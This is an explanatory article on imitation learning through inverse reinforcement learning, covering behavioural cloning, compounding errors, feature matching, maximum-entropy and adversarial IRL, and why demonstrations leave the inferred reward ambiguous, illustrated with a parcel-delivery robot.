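# Imitation through inverse reinforcement learning, and what is lost when the inferred reward is discarded

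## What does it mean to imitate by way of a reward?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system acquires a skill from recorded examples of an expert performing it. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing control program. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a motorist trades off on a highway, including following distance, speed, pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. They admitted that, although both could drive, they could not confidently write down how much weight each should get.

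Engineers can use an expert's examples to train a system in two ways. They can train it to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation, or they can infer what the expert was trying to achieve, express that as a numerical reward, and train the system to collect as much reward as possible. The second method produces an explicit estimate of the expert's goal, which engineers usually discard once training ends.

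### A delivery robot and its reward

Suppose a human operator spends several weeks steering a small wheeled robot by remote control as it carries parcels along pavements, and a log records every trip. The operator is the expert and the logged trips are the demonstrations.

Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. Its *state*, $s$, contains everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, the people nearby, the colour of the crossing light. An *action*, $a$, is something the robot can do in one time step, such as turning or braking. The *dynamics*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after an action; for example, braking is less likely to stop the robot on ice than on dry pavement. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward*, $R(s,a)$, is a number that scores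 a single step. For this robot it might be −1 for every step on the road, +10 for arriving at the door and a large penalty for bumping into someone.

What matters over a whole trip is the *discounted return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot takes three more steps, each with a reward of −1, and then receives 10 for arriving. Its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29, or 4.58.

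The *value function*, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return that the robot can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from there on. Reward and value can point in opposite directions. A robot waiting at a red light loses a point every step, yet its state has a high value if the customer's door is just across the road. The two quantities are linked by the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

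$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

One step nearer the door, the return is 6.2, and −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 again gives 4.58. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that many algorithms estimate values because anyone who has the value function of the best policy can find the best action by looking one step ahead. They add each action's reward to the discounted value of the states it may lead to, then take the action with the highest total. This calculation requires the reward, the dynamics and the value function, but a robot with a trained policy can move without any of them.

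Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy with a high expected return. In imitation, nobody has supplied the reward. The operator presumably had preferences about speed, kerbs and pedestrians, which theorists represent as a *true reward* that the operator pursues, but the log contains only states and actions.

### Copying the actions

*Behavioural cloning* does not use a reward. The engineer uses the log to train a model, such as a neural network, to predict the operator's action from the state. The method needs no trial runs and no knowledge of the dynamics.

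Behavioral cloning had an early success in ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built in the late 1980s to steer a van. *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (Kumar, 2019) recounts that the van drove through a 400-metre area of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second, in sunshine, after about 30 minutes of training on simulated road images. Other groups at the university had needed months to hand-tune vision software of similar quality. The project also ran into the method's main weakness. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of how to return to it.

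The delivery robot has the same trouble. Suppose its cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right, bringing the robot closer to the kerb than the operator ever took it. The policy has no training data from there, so its next action is partly a guess, and a bad guess takes the robot even further from the situations in its data. This build-up of mistakes is known as *compounding errors*. Standard supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, because the policy's own actions determine which states it meets later.

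Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy errs, measured on states that the expert visits, and let the task last $T$ steps. If one mistake did not lead to others, we would expect about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes. Under the classical bound, the expected number grows as $\varepsilon T^2$ in the worst case. At any given step, the robot has about an $\varepsilon$ chance of leaving the states the expert visits, and once it has left, it may err on every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Summing over the $T$ steps at which it could leave gives $\varepsilon T^2$. With one error in a thousand and a trip of 100 steps, $\varepsilon T$ is 0.1 mistakes and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10. Doubling the trip to 200 steps raises them to 0.2 and 40.

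*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the counterpart for discounted tasks without a fixed end:

$$\left|V^{\pi_{BC}} - V^{\pi_E}\right| \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_E}}\left[D_{TV}\big(\pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid s), \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the gap in expected return between the cloned policy and the expert's. $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions, and the bound averages it over states the expert visits. $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the task's length. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 100 steps, and its square is 10,000.

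These are upper bounds, and many tasks stay far below them. A robot on a wide, empty pavement can drift off course and return without penalty. But a low error on the operator's recordings doesn't assure an engineer that a task will stay far below the bounds.

Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes in which the learner acts for itself. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as behavioural cloning with a data-collection loop. The robot drives under its current policy, the expert labels each state it reached with the action it should have taken, and the engineer adds these pairs to the old data and retrains. After a few rounds, the data include the edge of the kerb and the operator's correction. If the policy fits these data well and the expert can recover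 from the learner's slips, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. However, the expert must remain available during training. Gammelli and colleagues also cover a variant that takes less of the expert's time, in which the robot requests help only when its estimated confidence falls below a threshold.

The robot could also practise without the expert, on a quiet street or in a simulator. But practice is of little use unless something scores the states the robot gets into. The log shows what to do only in states the operator visited, whereas a reward can score the states the robot reaches in practice.

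### Inferring the goal first

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes using it for imitation in two steps: learning a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is uniquely optimal, then running a reinforcement learning algorithm on that reward.

Suppose the log shows the operator taking the long way round a block whenever a school lets out. An inferred reward that explains this must contain a penalty for crowds big enough to outweigh the extra minute. Training then searches for the policy with the highest return under that reward, and tries streets and positions that appear nowhere in the log. A robot that has strayed towards the kerb can learn by trial that steering back gives a higher return than carrying on, even if the operator never demonstrated the manoeuvre.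 Kumar gives this as the reason IRL methods proved less prone to compounding errors than direct copying. The explanation depends on the inferred reward being right about the kerb, even though it was inferred from recordings in which the robot never went there. Training also requires a model of the dynamics or an environment to practise in, while behavioural cloning needs neither.

In practice, algorithms often alternate between the two stages. In the general scheme that Gammelli and colleagues give, the algorithm adjusts the reward, adjusts the policy to do well under the new reward, and repeats until both settle. Methods differ in how they make each adjustment.

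Training leaves the engineer with an inferred reward, which scores single steps, and a policy, which turns states into actions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also produce an estimated value function, which scores a state by everything likely to follow from it and so depends on both the dynamics and the policy. Normally the engineer installs only the policy on the robot, because running it is quick and requires no predictions about what will happen next.

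Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a clear early example of imitation by way of a reward. In each round it computes a set of reward weights and then a policy that is optimal for those weights. It outputs the list of policies without the weights, and a designer can test the policies and pick one.

### Why anyone wanted the reward

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. Part of the interest was scientific, since an observer can't see the reward function of a person or animal and has to infer it from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell named two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. A biologist with the second purpose wants the reward itself rather than a policy. An engineer with a delivery robot infers the reward only as a step towards a policy.

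But Ng and Russell also gave engineers a reason to infer the reward. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a sentence quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

A reward can be much more succinct than a policy, as one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows. Their simulated world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy had to specify what to do in 16,384 places. The reward needed only 64 weights, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and the random procedure that generated it left about nine in ten of them at zero. The reward was this short partly because the researchers had divided the grid into the right blocks beforehand. The reward alone is also not enough to act on, because turning it back into behaviour requires the dynamics and a good deal of computation.

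The case for transfer is easiest to see when something changes. If the council closes a street, the old policy may keep sending the robot into it. The operator still wants parcels to arrive quickly and nobody to get hurt, so an engineer who has the reward can combine it with the new street map and train a new policy without recording new trips. Gammelli and colleagues make a similar point with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction but fail at junctions the expert never visited, while a robot that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply that preference anywhere. The reward is also useful when the robot itself changes, since the best route for the operator's robot may be a poor one for a heavier model that needs longer to brake.

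This is a strong argument about the *true* reward, and Abbeel and Ng described the idea as a presupposition on which reinforcement learning rests. The argument may not hold for an *inferred* reward, because many reward functions can account for the same behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the original motivation but calls it unclear whether an inferred reward carries over to new dynamics, then gives conditions under which one does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how experts behave, such transfer cannot be guaranteed in general, even when the new dynamics are close to the old.

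Common practice avoids the difficulty by requiring less of the reward. Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim about transferability in their introduction, but the guarantee they proved doesn't depend on it. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the true reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough to reproduce the operator's driving on the operator's own streets. But Ng and Russell recommended the reward because it would still apply when circumstances changed, and a robot that keeps only the policy has no reward to fall back on when they do.

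Whether that matters depends on what the discarded reward could have contributed. If the policy is already optimal for the inferred reward, and the robot works in the same dynamics in which it trained, then consulting the reward cannot lead to a better action, as measured by that reward. But trained policies are rarely optimal, and the dynamics can change, for example when a street closes. The people responsible for the robot may also want to inspect and correct what it was trained to pursue. Keeping the reward might help with any of these problems, for example by letting the robot compare the likely outcomes of several actions before it moves. It might also do harm if the reward is wrong in places where the operator never drove. The practical question is therefore what, if anything, engineers lose by keeping only the policy, and when they would do better to keep the reward too.

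## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations and then optimised?

The early algorithms restrict what the reward can look like. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, they might indicate whether it is on the road and how crowded its surroundings are. An engineer chooses these features, and the weights $w^*$ are unknown.

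### Matching the expert's features

With a reward of this form, a policy's expected return depends only on how much of each feature the policy accumulates. Abbeel and Ng called these discounted totals the *feature expectations*:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot spends its first two steps on the road and never returns, its total for the road feature is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. The expected return is the weighted sum of the expected feature totals, $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The engineer estimates the operator's totals, $\mu_E$, by averaging over the logged trips.

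A policy with the same totals as the operator earns the same return, whatever the weights are. Near matches are almost as good. If the weight vector has length at most 1, then

$$\left|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E\right| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert$$

so a policy whose totals lie within $\varepsilon$ of the operator's has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the operator's. This is why the algorithm can promise good performance on a reward that it never finds. It runs as follows:

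1. Pick any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its totals and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version of step 2, the projection method. Suppose the two features are time on the road and time in crowds, and the operator's totals are (2, 1) while the first policy's are (4, 4). The method sets the weights to the operator's totals minus the policy's, (−2, −3), which penalises both features. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy with totals (0, 2), which never uses the road but still spends some time in crowds. The mixture of the two policies that comes closest to the operator's totals uses the first on 30% of trips and the second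 on 70%, for totals of (1.2, 2.6). This reduces the distance to the operator's totals from 3.6 to 1.8. The new weights are the operator's totals minus the mixture's, (0.8, −1.6).

The second set of weights rewards the robot for being on the road, although nothing suggests that the operator prefers roads. The weight is positive because the learner now avoids roads more than the operator does. The weights in any round therefore describe how the expert differs from the learner's policies so far, not what the expert wants.

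In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the inferred weights mostly made sense but were not exact. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style, as judged by eye. Collisions had a negative weight for the careful style and a positive one for the style that involved trying to hit other cars. Another style was to keep to the middle lane and ignore all other traffic. Its collision weight was 0.009, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane, although indifference to collisions would mean a weight of zero.

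The guarantee also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and a permitted error of 1 in a return that cannot exceed 10, the formula gives about 12,000 recorded trips. The driving experiment used one recording per style, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data a real task needs.

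### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different policies, and mixtures of policies, can have the same feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's method does not say which to prefer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random distribution over paths that still matches the expert's totals, on the grounds that any other choice adds preferences for which the demonstrations give no evidence. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution gives each path $\zeta$ the probability

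$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ holds the path's feature totals, $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The expert may therefore take a poor route now and then without contradicting the model.

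Inference means finding the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The direction in which to change the weights turns out to be very simple:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

$L$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and $\tilde{f}$ is the expert's average feature total. The gradient of $L$ is $\tilde{f}$ minus the same average for the learner, so if the learner spends more time in crowds than the expert does, the weight on crowds falls.

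Suppose the delivery robot has three routes to a door. One takes 2 minutes and passes a crowded school gate, another goes round the block in 3 minutes, and the last crosses a park in 5. In ten recorded trips, the operator took the school route once, the block route eight times and the park route once, averaging 3.1 minutes and 0.1 crowds per trip. With the weights on minutes and crowds both at zero, the learner picks each route a third of the time and averages 3.33 minutes and 0.33 crowds. The operator's averages are both 0.23 lower than the learner's, so with a step size of 1 both weights become −0.23.

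The school route now has a return of 2 × (−0.23) − 0.23, or −0.70. The block route's return is also −0.70, and the park route's is −1.17. Exponentiating each return and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the third column of probabilities below.

| Route | Operator | Learner at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School gate: 2 minutes, 1 crowd | 10% | 33% | 38% | 32% |
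| Round the block: 3 minutes, no crowd | 80% | 33% | 38% | 42% |
| Through the park: 5 minutes, no crowd | 10% | 33% | 24% | 26% |

The first update makes the crowded route more likely, because the penalty on time favours the shortest trip. The learner's average time then nearly matches the operator's, but it meets 0.38 crowds per trip, compared with the operator's 0.1. The second update corrects this almost entirely by increasing the crowd penalty. Repeated updates converge on −1.04 per minute and −3.12 per crowd, at which point the learner's probabilities equal the operator's. Under the inferred reward, avoiding a crowd is worth three minutes of travel.

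The learner's feature totals depend on the current weights, so the algorithm must recalculate them at every gradient step. With three routes, the calculation takes a few lines. On a larger map, Ziebart and colleagues use a backward pass from the destination to turn the current reward into action probabilities, then a forward pass to count how often a learner acting on those probabilities would visit each state. Running both passes is close to solving the whole planning problem each time.

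"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" applied its method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. To reduce computation time, it considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The gain is modest, but each weight has a meaning a person can check, such as the penalty in seconds for a hard left turn.

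### Adversarial imitation

Both methods depend on the features. If no weighting of them can express what the operator cares about, a policy may match every total and still behave differently. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, allowed the reward to be any function of state and action, and worked out what policy the two stages would then produce. (They wrote in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

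Their result uses the *occupancy measure*, a discounted count of how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The occupancy measure is thus a list of feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair, and two policies that share it earn the same return under every possible reward. Ho and Ermon proved that maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields

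$$\arg\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. $\psi$ is a penalty that the engineer places on the reward function to prevent overfitting. $\psi^*$, which is derived from $\psi$, measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. Without a penalty, the two stages reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

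The proof uses duality. Finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's is an optimisation problem with one constraint for each state-action pair. A standard way to solve such a problem attaches a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. The multipliers rise for pairs that the learner visits too rarely and fall for pairs that it visits too often, until the constraints hold. Ho and Ermon showed that the inferred reward is this set of multipliers, while the policy is the solution to the problem. IRL finds the multipliers, and the reinforcement learning that follows recovers the policy from them.

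An engineer who wants only the policy can therefore reduce the distance between the two occupancy measures directly. Exact matching would be a mistake with real data, because a finite log omits most state-action pairs and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a softer distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and estimates it with a discriminator. In Ho and Ermon's convention the discriminator's output, $D(s,a)$, is the estimated probability that a pair came from the *learner*. The objective is

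$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)\Big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the method favours randomness. The discriminator raises the sum by telling the sources apart, and the policy lowers the objective by producing pairs that look like the expert's.

In each round, the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator takes one training step on the new data and the demonstrations, and the policy takes one small reinforcement learning step with the reward $-\log D(s,a)$. A state-action pair earns 0.11 if the discriminator gives a 90% probability that it came from the learner, and 2.30 if that probability is 10%. The reward changes each round with the discriminator until, in the ideal case, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

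Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm-control task, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to train on the true reward.

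Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a form from which an engineer can extract a reward. Their method is known as AIRL, and its $D$ is the probability that a step came from the *expert*:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The policy is trained to maximise $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the demonstrations. The discriminator contains two learned functions, the inferred reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$. Fu and colleagues added $h$ so that $g$ would remain useful when the environment changes.

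### The cost of the loop

In all these methods, inference and optimisation alternate. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common structure as a game between a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $f$:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f}\; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

$J(\pi, f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$. One player looks for the reward that maximises the expert's return minus the learner's, and the other improves the learner's policy. In the classic versions, the policy player solves a full reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes. GAIL instead makes small updates to both the reward and the policy, but the learner must still discover over the course of training which behaviour scores well.

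Finding where the reward is can take very many interactions. Suppose a robot makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row and the current reward is zero everywhere except at one of the final positions. There are $2^{20}$ of these, a little over a million, and the robot gets no guidance until it happens on the right one. The next reward may be somewhere else, so the robot may have to search again. Swamy and colleagues prove that standard IRL can need a number of interactions proportional to $|A|^T$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $T$ the number of steps, just to get within half of the best possible return. Most practical rewards give more guidance than this. But even when the search is feasible, it is odd, because the demonstrations already show where good behaviour leads.

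Swamy and colleagues started the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms works backwards. It first learns what to do at the last step, starting from states the expert had reached by then, then learns the step before, and so on. The learner never has to search the whole tree, so the number of interactions grows polynomially with $T$ instead of exponentially.

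A learner that makes this saving by always practising from the expert's states may not know how to reach them, and in the worst case its loss grows with $T^2$, as in behavioural cloning. It still has an advantage over cloning because it sees the consequences of its own later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a track with three rows, on which the expert stays in the middle and only the bottom row is bad. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, a cloned policy still goes straight at the first step, as the expert does. A learner that has practised moves up first, so that a slip leaves it in the middle row.

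Their practical method, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of practice, for example by starting half of the runs from expert states and half from the normal starting point. It found good policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, so the researchers made the tasks harder by having the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones. FILTER requires the ability to place the robot in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the real world.

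*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) replaces that requirement with a weaker one. The expert need not be optimal for the rewards that come up during training. In the projection example above, the second set of weights gave 0.8 for time on the road, and the best policy for it might be to drive up and down an empty road all day. Finding that policy would waste effort and pull the learner away from the operator. Ren and colleagues prove that the learner only has to do as well as the expert, on average over the sequence of rewards, to perform nearly as well as the expert on the true reward.

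Ren and colleagues built two algorithms on this result. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the learner's own experience and the demonstrations, so its data includes good states from the start. HyPER also learns a model of the dynamics and starts practice runs from expert states inside the model, where it can reset freely. On simulated walking tasks, HyPER reached expert-level returns within 150,000 real steps, while the methods without a model were given a million. In a large maze, every earlier interactive method they tried, including FILTER, scored zero. Swamy and colleagues had reported record results for FILTER on the same kind of maze, but Ren and colleagues explain that those runs had also mixed expert data into training. Much of the benefit in mazes may therefore come from the expert's actions rather than the resets.

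Whether a method can be both cheap in practice runs and free of compounding errors depends on what the learner is able to do. Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, show that no algorithm achieves both in the worst case without further assumptions. For a method that resets to expert states, with unlimited demonstrations, they bound the gap in return by

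$$T^2\varepsilon + T\varepsilon_\Pi + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

The policy-search error, $\varepsilon$, shrinks with more practice, and the last term shrinks as the number of rounds, $n$, grows ($|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions). More training cannot reduce $\varepsilon_\Pi$, which measures how far the policies available to the learner fall short of choosing the best action in every state the expert visits, whichever candidate reward is used. The total gap can grow in proportion to $T$ if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is small, but the growth is quadratic again if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is as large as $T$.

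A robot often cannot do what its teacher does, because it has different sensors or joints. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. It recommends starting some practice runs from states that the learner is more likely to be able to reach, taken from other recordings such as clumsier robot demonstrations. In the paper's simulations, this improved performance when the extra states resembled those that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

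Other researchers try to remove the loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains each component once and takes its signal for the reward directly from the demonstrations. It recovers rewards as well as or better than established IRL methods, in much less training time. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) goes back to matching expected features and adjusts the policy without optimising an explicit reward, so an engineer who uses it has no trained reward model to keep.

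An older shortcut, used by IQ-Learn, is to learn a Q-function, which gives the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. The reward is then the difference between values at successive steps. Ren and colleagues object that a Q-function contains information about the dynamics as well as the goal. If the demonstrations came from several robots with slightly different wheel friction, the method's estimates might be inconsistent, even if all the operators had the same goal.

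## Why do demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous?

An IRL algorithm returns one reward, but many others would explain the same demonstrations equally well. All of these rewards, including the one returned, make up the *feasible set*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described this set exactly for the simple case where the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the policy is optimal, and the reward depends only on the state.

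Label the expert's action in every state $a_1$. Let $R$ list the rewards of all the states, and let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for a state gives the probability of each next state after action $a$. The Bellman equation for the expert's policy is $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rest of the derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides, takes one step. The expert collects the current state's reward whatever it does, so another action can only be better if it leads to more valuable states. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state and for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

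$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because it makes the left side zero. Every policy is then optimal, including the expert's. The same is true of any constant reward. Adding two rewards that explain a policy also gives a reward that explains it.

Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by choosing the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere and turns the search into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But preferring a wide margin is a convention, and there is no evidence in the demonstrations that the expert's true reward has one.

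### Scaling and shaping

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with zero for states in which the task has ended. Then replace the reward $r$ for each step from $s$ to $s'$ with

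$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trip of $T$ steps, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If a trip finishes the task, $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, so its return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This change is the same for every complete trip from the same start, so the best trip is still the best.

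A tiny environment shows how different two such rewards can look. From a start state, "left" leads to A and "right" leads to B. Leaving either state ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Step | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Left", from the start to A | 0 | 4 |
| "Right", from the start to B | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving A | 1 | −3 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 |
| **Total through A** | **1** | **1** |
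| **Total through B** | **0** | **0** |

The alternative reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 4 at A and zero elsewhere. Both give a total of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so no behaviour in this environment can tell them apart. Yet someone who read the alternative reward would conclude that the expert dislikes being in A. (The equivalence also depends on "left" leading to A. If the dynamics change, the two rewards can recommend opposite actions.)

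When the expert is always optimal, the feasible set contains much more than scaled and shaped copies. An expert who always goes left shows only that the total through A is at least as high as the total through B, and the difference could be 1 or 1,000. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much the reward can still vary when the observer sees only an optimal expert's trips. Rewards in states that the expert never visits, such as the edge of the kerb for the delivery robot, can take almost any value, as long as going there doesn't become better than what the expert does.

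### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert who sometimes chooses badly reveals more about the reward. If the delivery operator had always gone round the block, we could infer from the log only that avoiding the crowd at the school gate was worth at least the extra minute. Because the log also includes one trip past the school and one through the park, maximum-entropy IRL can estimate that avoiding the crowd was worth three minutes.

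This inference requires a model of the expert's randomness. In a common one, the expert maximises expected return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy, so a larger $\lambda$ means more random behaviour. Its action probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where the Q-function and the value function both include the entropy bonus. A reward of zero everywhere no longer explains everything, because it predicts an expert who picks every action equally often.

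Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that is consistent with such a policy. Taking logarithms and writing $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right] + v(s)$$

The observer can put any function $v$ into this formula. Each choice yields exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal and $v$ is the value function. The policy does not show which $v$ is correct. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the 100 values of $v$, one per state, remain free.

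In the left/right environment with $\lambda = 1$, the expert goes left 73% of the time. Suppose the observer knows the correct values for the start (1.31) and B (0) but has to guess the value of A. If the guess is 1, the inferred reward for "left" is −0.31 − 1 + 1.31 = 0, which is the true reward. If the guess is −3, the inferred reward is −0.31 + 3 + 1.31 = 4, which is the alternative reward. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from preferences about future states.

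An observer can infer the size of the reward only if they know $\lambda$, which measures how careless the operator is. Doubling the true reward would raise the share of left turns from 73% to 88%, but doubling $\lambda$ as well would bring it back to 73%. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ therefore can't distinguish a careful operator with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

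Skalse and colleagues obtained the same kind of result for another standard model of noise and allowed the reward to depend on the state that follows an action, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose braking on ice stops the robot half the time. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as +5 for stopping and −5 for sliding. The operator controls only whether to brake, so both rewards produce the same behaviour.

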